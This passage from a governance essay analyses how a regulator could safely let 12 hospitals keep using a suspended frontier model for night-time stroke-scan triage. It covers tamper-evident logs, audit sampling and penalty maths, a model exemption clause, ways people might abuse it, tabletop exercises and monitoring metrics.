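Suppose a manager later changes 02:14 to 01:50. The first entry would no longer match the fingerprint stored in the second. The manager could recalculate the whole chain, but the new final fingerprint would not match the regulator's copy. Step 4 is essential because a hospital that held the only copy could rewrite the whole log undetected. The manager could still alter entries made since the hospital last sent the regulator a fingerprint.

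US certification rules for medical record software already require part of this. Under *§170.315(d)(10) Auditing actions on health information*, the software must be unable to change, overwrite or delete logged actions, must detect any alteration of the log, and may let only a limited set of users turn logging off. *Blockchain-enabled EHR access auditing* goes further by proposing to record the user, time and purpose of each access on a blockchain, a chained log that many computers hold jointly. A blockchain would help if hospitals did not trust the regulator to keep its copy safe, but otherwise sending fingerprints to the regulator is simpler.

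Neither kind of log can show whether an entry was true when someone made it. If a doctor logs a patient who doesn't exist at 02:10, the log will preserve the false entry intact, so the reviewer also needs the arrival record and the rota.

### How many uses to review

If a regulator can't review every use, it can review a random sample. Let q be the probability that the reviewer picks a given use, and d the probability that the reviewer recognises misuse in a use that they pick. The reviewer then catches a given false claim with probability qd and misses it with probability 1 − qd. If each outcome is independent of the others, the reviewer misses all of n false claims with probability (1 − qd)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

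1 − (1 − qd)ⁿ.

With d at 0.8, the results are:

| False claims | 5% of uses reviewed | 25% reviewed | All reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 18% | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 56% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Reviewing a 5% sample of claims has a reasonable chance of exposing a hospital that lies every week, but it would rarely catch somebody who lies once. On average, the reviewer would first catch a persistent liar at the twenty-fifth false claim. That might be tolerable for scan readings, but not for access to a model that can attack computer networks.

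The independence assumption makes some of these figures too optimistic. A reviewer fooled by one forged rota will probably believe the next one too. In the extreme case, a claimant's story either works every time or never does. The chance of catching at least one of 20 false claims then falls from 56% to 51% with the 5% sample. If every use is reviewed, the chance stays at 80% however many false claims there are. Changing reviewers or occasionally visiting the hospital helps because either may expose a story that earlier reviews accepted.

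Hospitals cannot review every entry in their ordinary access logs because there are far too many, but emergency activations of a suspended model should be rare enough to review each one. If they are not, either the exemption is too broad or the hospital needs a permanent solution.

### What penalty would deter a false claim

Let G be the claimant's gain from a false claim and P the penalty for one that the reviewer catches. Suppose the claimant keeps the gain either way. The expected result of lying is then G − qdP, which is a loss only if

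qdP > G.

Suppose a false claim is worth $100,000 and a review detects 80% of the false claims it examines. If the reviewer samples 5% of uses, the penalty has to exceed $2.5 million to make false claims unprofitable on average. If the reviewer checks every use, the penalty only has to exceed $125,000. Confiscating the gain as well changes the condition to qd(P + G) > G, where q is the share of uses reviewed, d is the chance that a review detects a false claim, P is the penalty and G is the gain. With the 5% sample, this lowers the necessary penalty only to $2.4 million.

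Reviewing all of a claimant's earlier uses after catching one false claim helps much more. Suppose a hospital plans 20 false claims, and the regulator would find and penalise all of them if it caught one. Each claim then has a 56% chance of being penalised instead of 4%, so a penalty of about $180,000 per claim would deter the plan. This depends on logs that the hospital can't edit. It doesn't deter someone who intends to lie only once, so new users should expect a review every time.

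Even a heavy fine may not deter a large AI company. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. With a 4% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is €12 million, which a company might accept to train a valuable model. If reviewing every use raises that chance to 80%, the expected fine is €240 million.

The formula also treats the claimant as one person who knows the odds. In practice, a manager may collect a bonus for keeping a project on schedule while the company pays the fine years later. This is a reason for personal penalties, but these can also be slow or absent. Prosecutors declined to charge anyone over the exigent letters, and in April 2010, more than three years after the last known letter, the FBI was still considering whether to discipline the people involved.

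### Directing scarce reviewers

A regulator with too few reviewers can use software to set aside the uses that other records explain. In the University of Michigan data mentioned earlier, *Explanation-Based Auditing* looked for a link in the hospital's database between each patient and the employee who had opened the record, such as an appointment between the two. The software also inferred which employees worked together, so that an appointment with a doctor could explain why that doctor's nurse had opened the record.

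The headline figure of over 94% of accesses explained depends heavily on repeat accesses, which the software counted as explained because the same person had opened the record before. That rule would also excuse a snooper's second look. When Fabbri and LeFevre considered only first accesses, data on appointments, patient visits and documents explained about 11% of them. Adding laboratory, medication and radiology data and the inferred groups raised this to 73%.

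Adding the laboratory, medication and radiology data also made the software more likely to explain invented accesses. The researchers tested this by mixing in an equal number of invented accesses that paired employees and patients at random. At one setting, about 93% of the accesses that the software explained were real before the data were added, but only 66% were afterwards. Even if the software explained 94% of real accesses, about 270,000 of the week's 4.5 million would remain unexplained. Many came from staff such as the nurses who place intravenous lines all over the hospital, so an unexplained access is a reason to investigate but not evidence of guilt. Fabbri and Lefevre (2013), in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, later used patients' diagnoses to explain more accesses and leave fewer for manual review.

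The method should suit the scan reader, because a genuine use leaves a record of an emergency arrival, an order for a brain scan and a rota showing no radiologist on duty. If software matches 290 of 300 scans to all three records, the reviewer can examine the other ten and a few of the matched ones, in case somebody is forging orders. The method is much less suitable for a general-purpose model, because its legitimate uses leave no standard set of records.

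Another approach is to concentrate reviews where a false claim would bring the most benefit. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game in which the auditor first chooses how often to inspect each target and how severely to punish violations. The potential violator sees this policy and picks the most attractive target. The best policy is hard to calculate exactly, so the paper provides an efficient algorithm that approximates it as closely as the auditor wants.

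A small example shows why the allocation matters. In one week, a regulator receives 90 claims to use scan readers and 10 to use a general-purpose model. A false claim to use a scan reader is worth $500, and a false claim to use the general-purpose model is worth $50,000. The penalty is $100,000, d is 0.8, and the staff can review eight claims.

| How the regulator uses its eight reviews | Expected penalty, scan reader | Expected penalty, general model | Whom it deters |
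|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from all 100 claims | $6,400 | $6,400 | Scan-reader claimants only |
| One scan-reader claim and seven general-model claims, each chosen at random | About $890 | $56,000 | Both |

The regulator has to choose requests for review at random within each group. If it always reviewed the seven largest requests for the general model, a dishonest claimant would ask for slightly less.

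Later papers make the model more realistic. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows several auditors with different specialities and a separate punishment for each target. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) applies the approach to databases such as hospital records, where staff cannot investigate every alert, and lets a potential snooper decide not to snoop. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) and *Strategic Signaling for Utility Control in Audit Games* (2022) consider when an auditor should send warnings. Warnings could matter for AI exemptions, since nearly half the users in Porto turned back when they saw one.

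These models work best when an inspection shows conclusively whether misuse occurred. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) provides efficient audit policies but lists noisy or partial verification as an open problem. A review of AI use will often be both, because power readings can mislead and the developer may be the only party who understands the AI model. A regulator can use the mathematics to divide its staff's time, but its estimates of G and d will be rough, so it should revise them as cases come in.

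### What a review cannot undo

The FBI could delete phone records from its databases, but agents who had read them could still remember them. In one case, it obtained reporters' call records with an exigent letter and kept them in a database for more than three years before inspectors found the problem. A trained model is harder to recover because the regulator may not know how many copies exist, and nobody can recall published weights.

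A fine doesn't repair that damage, and it may not deter misuse either. A start-up about to run out of money can't pay more than it owns, so a penalty of $1 billion deters it no more than one of $10 million. A foreign government that wants a copy of a model may not care about fines. Training dangerous models and getting access to them therefore need prior approval and a technical limit on computing, with the review as a supplement.

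### Protecting honest users

Penalties can also deter people from using an exemption in a real emergency, just as the access log deterred some hospital staff in Oslo from legitimate work. A doctor who saw a colleague prosecuted over an override might hesitate to use a suspended model, even for a patient who needed it.

The deterrence condition makes this worse if a regulator applies it to everyone. If a reviewer wrongly condemns an honest use with probability f, the honest user expects to lose qfP. When a liar stands to gain $100,000 and d is 0.8, deterrence requires qP to be at least $125,000. If f is 2%, each honest use then carries an expected penalty of at least $2,500. A company may accept that as a cost of business, but a doctor earns nothing from using the exemption and can avoid the risk by leaving the model off.

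Reviewing more uses and lowering the fine leaves this average unchanged, although a doctor will probably fear a small fine less than a remote chance of ruin. Only a more accurate reviewer or a different penalty for the doctor reduces the average. Since a doctor has little to gain from a false claim, the large penalties should fall on the organisation and any managers who profited.

A drafter can also directly protect those who act in good faith. Until March 2006, US law let phone and internet companies voluntarily hand over customer records if they "reasonably" believed that somebody was in immediate danger of death or serious injury. Congress then changed the test to a belief held "in good faith" and dropped the word "immediate". The newer wording gives more protection to a company that has minutes to decide, but it also protects one that believes a forged request without checking.

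A person who claims an emergency exemption should have to meet a stricter test than sincerity. One FBI supervisor who signed 139 exigent letters knew their statement about subpoenas was inaccurate, but told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that he "thought it was all part of the program". He may well have believed the practice was lawful. A clause that excused every sincere belief would let people avoid responsibility by never asking what they were signing.

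The protection could instead cover a user who honestly believed there was a danger, recorded the facts behind that belief at the time, and stayed within the permission. The reviewer would judge the decision on what the user knew then. An email about the FBI's own clean-up said that this kind of judgement "requires time travel". The protection would cover a doctor whose suspected stroke patient turns out to have a migraine, but not one who knowingly invented the symptoms. Users who report their own mistakes before a review should face a lower penalty, because otherwise an honest doctor who notices an error in the record has a reason to keep quiet.

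## Testing a draft clause and monitoring it in use

Suppose a regulator suspends a frontier model because somebody found a way to make it hack into other companies' systems. A network of 12 hospitals uses the same model to triage brain scans at night, when most of its radiologists are at home. The model has about a trillion parameters and processes 5,000 tokens per scan, which takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP, as in the earlier example. The clause below would let the hospitals keep using the model for this triage alone. Its numbers are invented, and a drafter should try to abuse it before adopting it.

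### A model clause for 12 hospitals

1. Eligibility. The 12 hospitals named in the schedule may use the suspended model for one function: flagging suspected strokes and bleeding on emergency brain scans between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m.
2. Trigger. A hospital may activate the exemption when the treating doctor suspects a stroke or bleed and no radiologist can start reading the scan within 30 minutes.
3. Approver. The treating doctor and the senior nurse on duty activate it together and may start at once. Within 24 hours of a hospital's first activation, the network's chief medical officer must ask the regulator's duty officer for approval. The duty officer calls back on the registered number and answers within four hours. If the answer is no, the hospital stops immediately.
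4. Permitted model. The hospital may use only version 3.1, unmodified except for security fixes that the supplier reports the same day. The model may return only "suspected stroke", "suspected bleed", "neither" or "unreadable". Nobody may train any model with the exempt computing or its outputs.
5. Computing allowance. Each activation may use 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Over the whole suspension, each hospital may use 10²⁰ FLOP, and the network and its affiliates may together use 5 × 10²⁰.
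6. Expiry. An activation ends when a radiologist takes over, or after 12 hours. The hospital's permission ends 72 hours after its first activation, or as soon as the regulator finds a fault in the model's scan reading.
7. Renewal. A different duty officer may renew the permission once, for 72 hours, after seeing documents. A panel of a stroke doctor, a radiologist from outside the network and an AI evaluator may then renew it for up to 12 days at a time. The emergency route closes 30 days after the suspension begins. If a hospital applies for a waiver by day 15, the waiver office must decide by day 30.
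8. Fallback duty. Each hospital must keep a radiologist on call who can start reading within 60 minutes, and test this live every three months. The chief medical officer must file a plan to cut the time to 30 minutes within six months.
9. Log. For each activation, the hospital records who activated it, the case number, the time of the scan, the radiologist's reply, the model version, the FLOP used and the end time. It files the record within 24 hours.
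10. Review. An inspector who took no part in the approval examines every activation within 14 days, and before the panel considers a renewal.
11. Penalty. An honest mistake, recorded at the time, carries no penalty. For each activation based on a false statement, the network pays $10,000 and the managers responsible lose the right to request exemptions. Anyone who trains a model pays up to $2 million a day and surrenders the model.

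The clause names two conditions because "scan triage" could cover many more. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Radiology Triage* describes a commercial product that checks for twelve, including rib fractures. A hospital should also have to explain why it has no quicker fallback. Radiology Business' *Radiologists debate the merits of AI for work list triage* reports that radiology practices already provide 24-hour cover without AI triage, using their own staff or contractors.

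If each of the 12 hospitals read 100 scans every night for 30 days, together they would use 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The network's allowance is somewhat higher than that, but it is only 1/200 of the 10²³ FLOP threshold at which the strictest draft treaty bans further training of an existing model.

The $10,000 penalty is based on the assumption that a false activation saves the network about $2,000, the price of a radiologist for the night. If the inspector examines every activation and recognises 80% of the false ones, any penalty above $2,500 makes lying unprofitable on average. The $2 million figure comes from the AI Kill Switch Act, the U.S. House bill discussed earlier, which sets it as the daily maximum for ordinary violations. The bill also forgives minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. Here the emergency route would have closed by then, so 48 hours is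 a more suitable period for correcting a log.

The fallback duty goes further than current law. Perez found that US continuity rules do not require hospitals, utilities or banks to be able to work without AI. Perez proposes a duty to maintain a defined minimum service, such as the capacity to triage patients.

### Six attempts to get round it

The simplest abuse is to relabel ordinary work as critical. Managers couldn't use the model to write up consultations this way, because paragraph 4 limits it to four fixed answers. They could more easily log routine brain scans as suspected strokes, since the allowance of 300 scans a night is about 200 more than a busy hospital needs. The inspector can catch this by comparing the number of scans with the number of suspected strokes the emergency department recorded. If a few routine scans get through, the harm is small.

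Splitting a large job among affiliates is more serious. Suppose the network's research company has a job that needs 10²¹ FLOP and gives each hospital a twelfth of it. Each share is about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is below the hospital's own limit, but the network would reach its joint limit halfway through the job. Whether the joint limit applies depends on who counts as an affiliate. The AI Kill Switch Act covers entities that control one another or have a common owner, which would leave out a second hospital network working with the first under a contract. Applying the joint limit to "the network, its affiliates and anyone working with them on the same job" would close this gap.

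Paragraph 7 can still allow endless renewal. The route closes on day 30, but the count starts again if the regulator lifts the suspension on day 29 and imposes a new one a week later, or if it suspends version 3.2 separately. The clause should allow each hospital 30 days of emergency permission in any twelve months for the same function, whichever version or suspension order is involved.

A forged request would gain little, because the duty officer calls the registered number and the permission covers only a scan reader on a registered account. A clever forger would instead pose as the chief medical officer and ask to add a thirteenth hospital to the schedule, because the draft doesn't specify who may change it. The draft should reserve that power for the regulator's head of licensing and forbid changes during a suspension. A real thirteenth hospital could still apply under the general standard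 for functions not on the list.

The draft doesn't deal well with a hospital that lets its fallback lapse to stay eligible for the exemption. If the on-call radiologist resigns and the managers don't find another, the hospital meets the trigger every night. It has broken paragraph 8, but refusing the exemption as punishment would harm stroke patients. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) offers the useful principle that whoever deploys an AI system must not create dependencies that prevent a safe shutdown, and must restore the ability to shut it down before the system continues safety-relevant work. A hospital can't always restore that ability overnight. The clause should therefore let the regulator hire an outside reading service for any hospital that fails or skips a live test, and bill the network. Patients would get a radiologist, and the managers would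 save nothing by leaving the post empty. The regulator would have to reserve the service's capacity beforehand, because several hospitals might need it at once.

Finally, somebody could keep outputs that the clause forbids. The four answers are worth little, but a frontier model often writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the supplier's server may store that text. A developer could train another model on thousands of such texts. Paragraph 4 bans the training but not the storage, so the inspector would have to discover the training later. The supplier should therefore encrypt the reasoning with a key that only the inspector holds, keep no readable copy, and delete the file when the review closes.

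### What rehearsals have revealed

A clause can survive all six attacks and still fail in an emergency because nobody knows how to reach the duty officer. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined how prepared governments and developers are for an AI system that human oversight fails to constrain. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and recommended that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. The report concerns stopping AI rather than exempting anyone from the stop, but an exemption also needs a threshold for when it must end.

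Officials in three European exercises lost time because they had no such thresholds. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which senior German, Dutch and French officials practised responding to criminals' use of a fictional AI model. The officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of acting, and had to rely on the developer's own account of the model's risks. These problems are a reason to put numbers such as "30 minutes" in the clause, and to have an independent evaluator examine the scan reader before any suspension.

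*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another RAND exercise. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Halfway through, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. In every run, they doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown and asked how to stop particular systems instead. They also wanted backup systems and a plan written before the crisis. Because they didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is far too broad for deciding what to spare inside a hospital.

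Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts rather than current or former officials, and RAND does not name a health department among the government departments invited. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what national security specialists would ask for than of what hospitals would need.

### A two-hour tabletop exercise

The 12 hospitals and the regulator could borrow RAND's format, in which 10 to 16 people discuss a crisis for two hours and the situation changes halfway through. A regulator can use this kind of exercise to test a draft. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, tested a draft playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators in the second exercise described in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*.

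The group should include the duty officer, the chief medical officer, a night nurse, an on-call radiologist and the supplier's engineer. The *Cyber Incident Scenario Exercise Evaluation Guide* (2026), written for a statewide hospital exercise in California, numbers each announcement and has a column for the time at which participants complete each task. A version for the model clause might look like this:

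| Scenario time | Announcement | What the observer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 01:00 | The regulator suspends the model | Does the supplier keep all 12 accounts connected? |
| Day 1, 02:10 | A suspected stroke patient arrives, with the radiologist an hour away | Can two people activate the exemption within five minutes? |
| Day 1, 02:30 | A caller asks to add a thirteenth hospital | Does the duty officer refuse? |
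| Day 2, 03:00 | The hospitals' login service fails | Can staff reach the radiologist without it? |
| Day 2, 17:00 | The regulator finds that the model misses some bleeds | Do all 12 hospitals stop within 15 minutes and confirm it? |
| Day 3, 09:00 | A doctor has been using a freely downloadable model instead | Who reports it, and to whom? |

Drafters are likely to forget the announcement on the second afternoon. Colgan and colleagues criticise current shutdown proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than on how to carry out the decision. Ending an exemption involves the same practical work. Participants should also agree what evidence would allow the hospitals to reconnect. Josephson (2026) points out in *The next cybersecurity test is whether care can continue* that organisations may disconnect from a partner quickly but take much longer to gather the evidence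 for reconnecting.

Afterwards, the group can score itself with the *Incident Management Measurement Toolkit* (Nelson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2024), which combines a 15-minute survey of the team with notes by an observer from another organisation. After a similar exercise at UHN, a Canadian hospital group, participants concluded that staff should declare a widespread outage early so everyone knows what is happening.

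Even a successful discussion cannot show whether a radiologist will really open a scan within the hour. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Operation Vital Signs National Cybersecurity Exercise Summary Recap* (2026) covers the first national tabletop exercise for US healthcare, held over two days in July. More than 500 people talked through the loss of login systems and outside suppliers. They exchanged useful contacts and rated the exercise highly.

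### A live switch to the fallback

Each hospital has to turn off the model's alerts to its staff for a night and have them use the fallback. A doctor who is not part of the test should watch the alerts on a separate screen and step in if the staff miss a stroke. The hospital records the time from each scan to its first reading, and how many patients the alerts would have found sooner. If the radiologist at home starts every reading within 30 minutes, the hospital no longer meets the trigger.

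*Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* shows how precisely a hospital can measure such a switch. A hospital with 1,936 inpatients and four emergency operations in progress took its information system offline for about 90 minutes from 2 a.m. Staff placed 22 orders for drugs, tests and examinations through a backup system. Nurses took about eight minutes to confirm an order, and staff completed one in just under 19 minutes on average. But the departments had prepared for the downtime, and 22 orders in the quietest part of the night do not show whether the backup could handle a busy evening.

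Unplanned failures are messier. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes eight hours without the clinical record system in a London intensive care unit. The unit's plan worked and staff switched to paper, but finding the cause took longer because the computer network had failed only in patches and the hospital had no general plan. ECRI's *When healthcare systems go dark* recommends practising partial and prolonged failures for this reason. Josephson adds that a backup may depend on the same login service as the system it replaces. The network should therefore run one test a year for three nights in a row, with the login service off for one of them.

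Staff also need materials that don't depend on a computer. A checklist in *When all computers shut down*, written after a cyberattack on a general hospital, includes blank paper records in every department, training in manual work and another way to reach colleagues when the hospital's contact lists are unavailable. For radiology, AuntMinnie's *ARRS* recommends a central log that records each scan, who read it and any critical findings. Hospitals can train people well on the normal system and still neglect this preparation. In a Kenyan hospital survey, *End user experiences of an electronic health records platform*, 95.9% of respondents said they had received adequate training in the electronic records, but only 27.2% said there were procedures for continuing care without them.

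### Six warning signs

Once the clause is in force, the regulator can calculate six metrics each month from the logs. The thresholds below are judgements, and the regulator should revise them once it has a few months of data. Crossing a threshold should prompt an inquiry rather than a penalty.

| Sign | How to calculate it | Look closer when |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activity under exemption | Nights with an activation, divided by all hospital-nights | Above 20% |
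| Repeat use | Nights on which the same hospital activates the exemption | More than 10 in 30 |
| Concentration | Share of activations from the two heaviest users | Above 33%, twice an equal share |
| Rejected claims | Activations that the inspector rejects, divided by all activations | Above 13% |
| Missing reasons | Entries with no reason that a reviewer can check | Above 5%, or many identical entries |
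| Time to approval | Time from request to the duty officer's answer | Over four hours, or routinely under five minutes |

The last sign has two thresholds because a slow answer leaves a false claimant with access for longer, and an officer who always agrees within a couple of minutes probably isn't calling anyone back. Low figures can be a bad sign too. If a hospital treats suspected strokes at night but never activates the exemption, its doctors may not know how to use it or may fear the penalty.

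### Ninety activations in one month

Suppose the suspension lasts 30 days and the hospitals activate the exemption 90 times. Two hospitals activate it on 27 nights each, for a total of 54, and the other ten account for the remaining 36. The inspector rejects nine of the 90 activations.

With 12 hospitals and 30 nights, there are 360 hospital-nights, so the network used the exemption on 25% of them. But the two heavy users activated it on 90% of their nights, and the other ten hospitals on 12%.

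The inspector rejected nine of the month's 90 activations, or 10%. If the inspector recognises 80% of false claims and never rejects a genuine one, about 11 claims were false, or one in eight. In the earlier example, letting hospitals start before approval stopped being worthwhile when more than one claim in six was false. One in six here is 15 false claims, of which the inspector would catch 12, giving the 13% threshold. The month's 10% is only slightly below that, and if claims are independent, it is compatible with a long-run rejection rate anywhere from about 5% to 18%. It also matters who made the rejected claims. If all nine came from the two heavy users, the inspector rejected one in six of their claims.

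The two hospitals made 60% of the activations, when an equal share would have been 17%. Their managers might be inventing emergencies to avoid paying for night radiologists, or the hospitals might take most of the region's stroke patients and have nobody to read the scans. The activation count would be the same in both cases. The ordinary review may not distinguish them either, because it relies partly on each hospital's own arrival records and rota, which managers could falsify.

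To tell misuse from dependence, the inspector should check each activation against two records that the hospital cannot edit: the ambulance service's log of suspected strokes and the on-call radiologist's own phone records. Some patients arrive by car, so even honest hospitals won't match every time. The inspector should therefore compare the heavy users' match rate with that of the other ten hospitals. Suppose 30 of the other hospitals' 36 activations match, or 83%. If 45 of the heavy users' 54 also match, the rates are the same and the heavy users probably do depend on the model. If only 18 match, that is 27 fewer than expected, and the inspector should investigate the managers. A smaller gap might mean only that more of the heavy users' patients arrive by car, which the inspector can check by interviewing a sample of those patients.

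If the two hospitals do depend on the model, they need a waiver instead of an emergency exemption. The inspector should also look at their rotas from before the suspension. If either hospital had a night radiologist then and let that radiologist's contract lapse, the regulator should bring in the outside reading service and charge the network for it.
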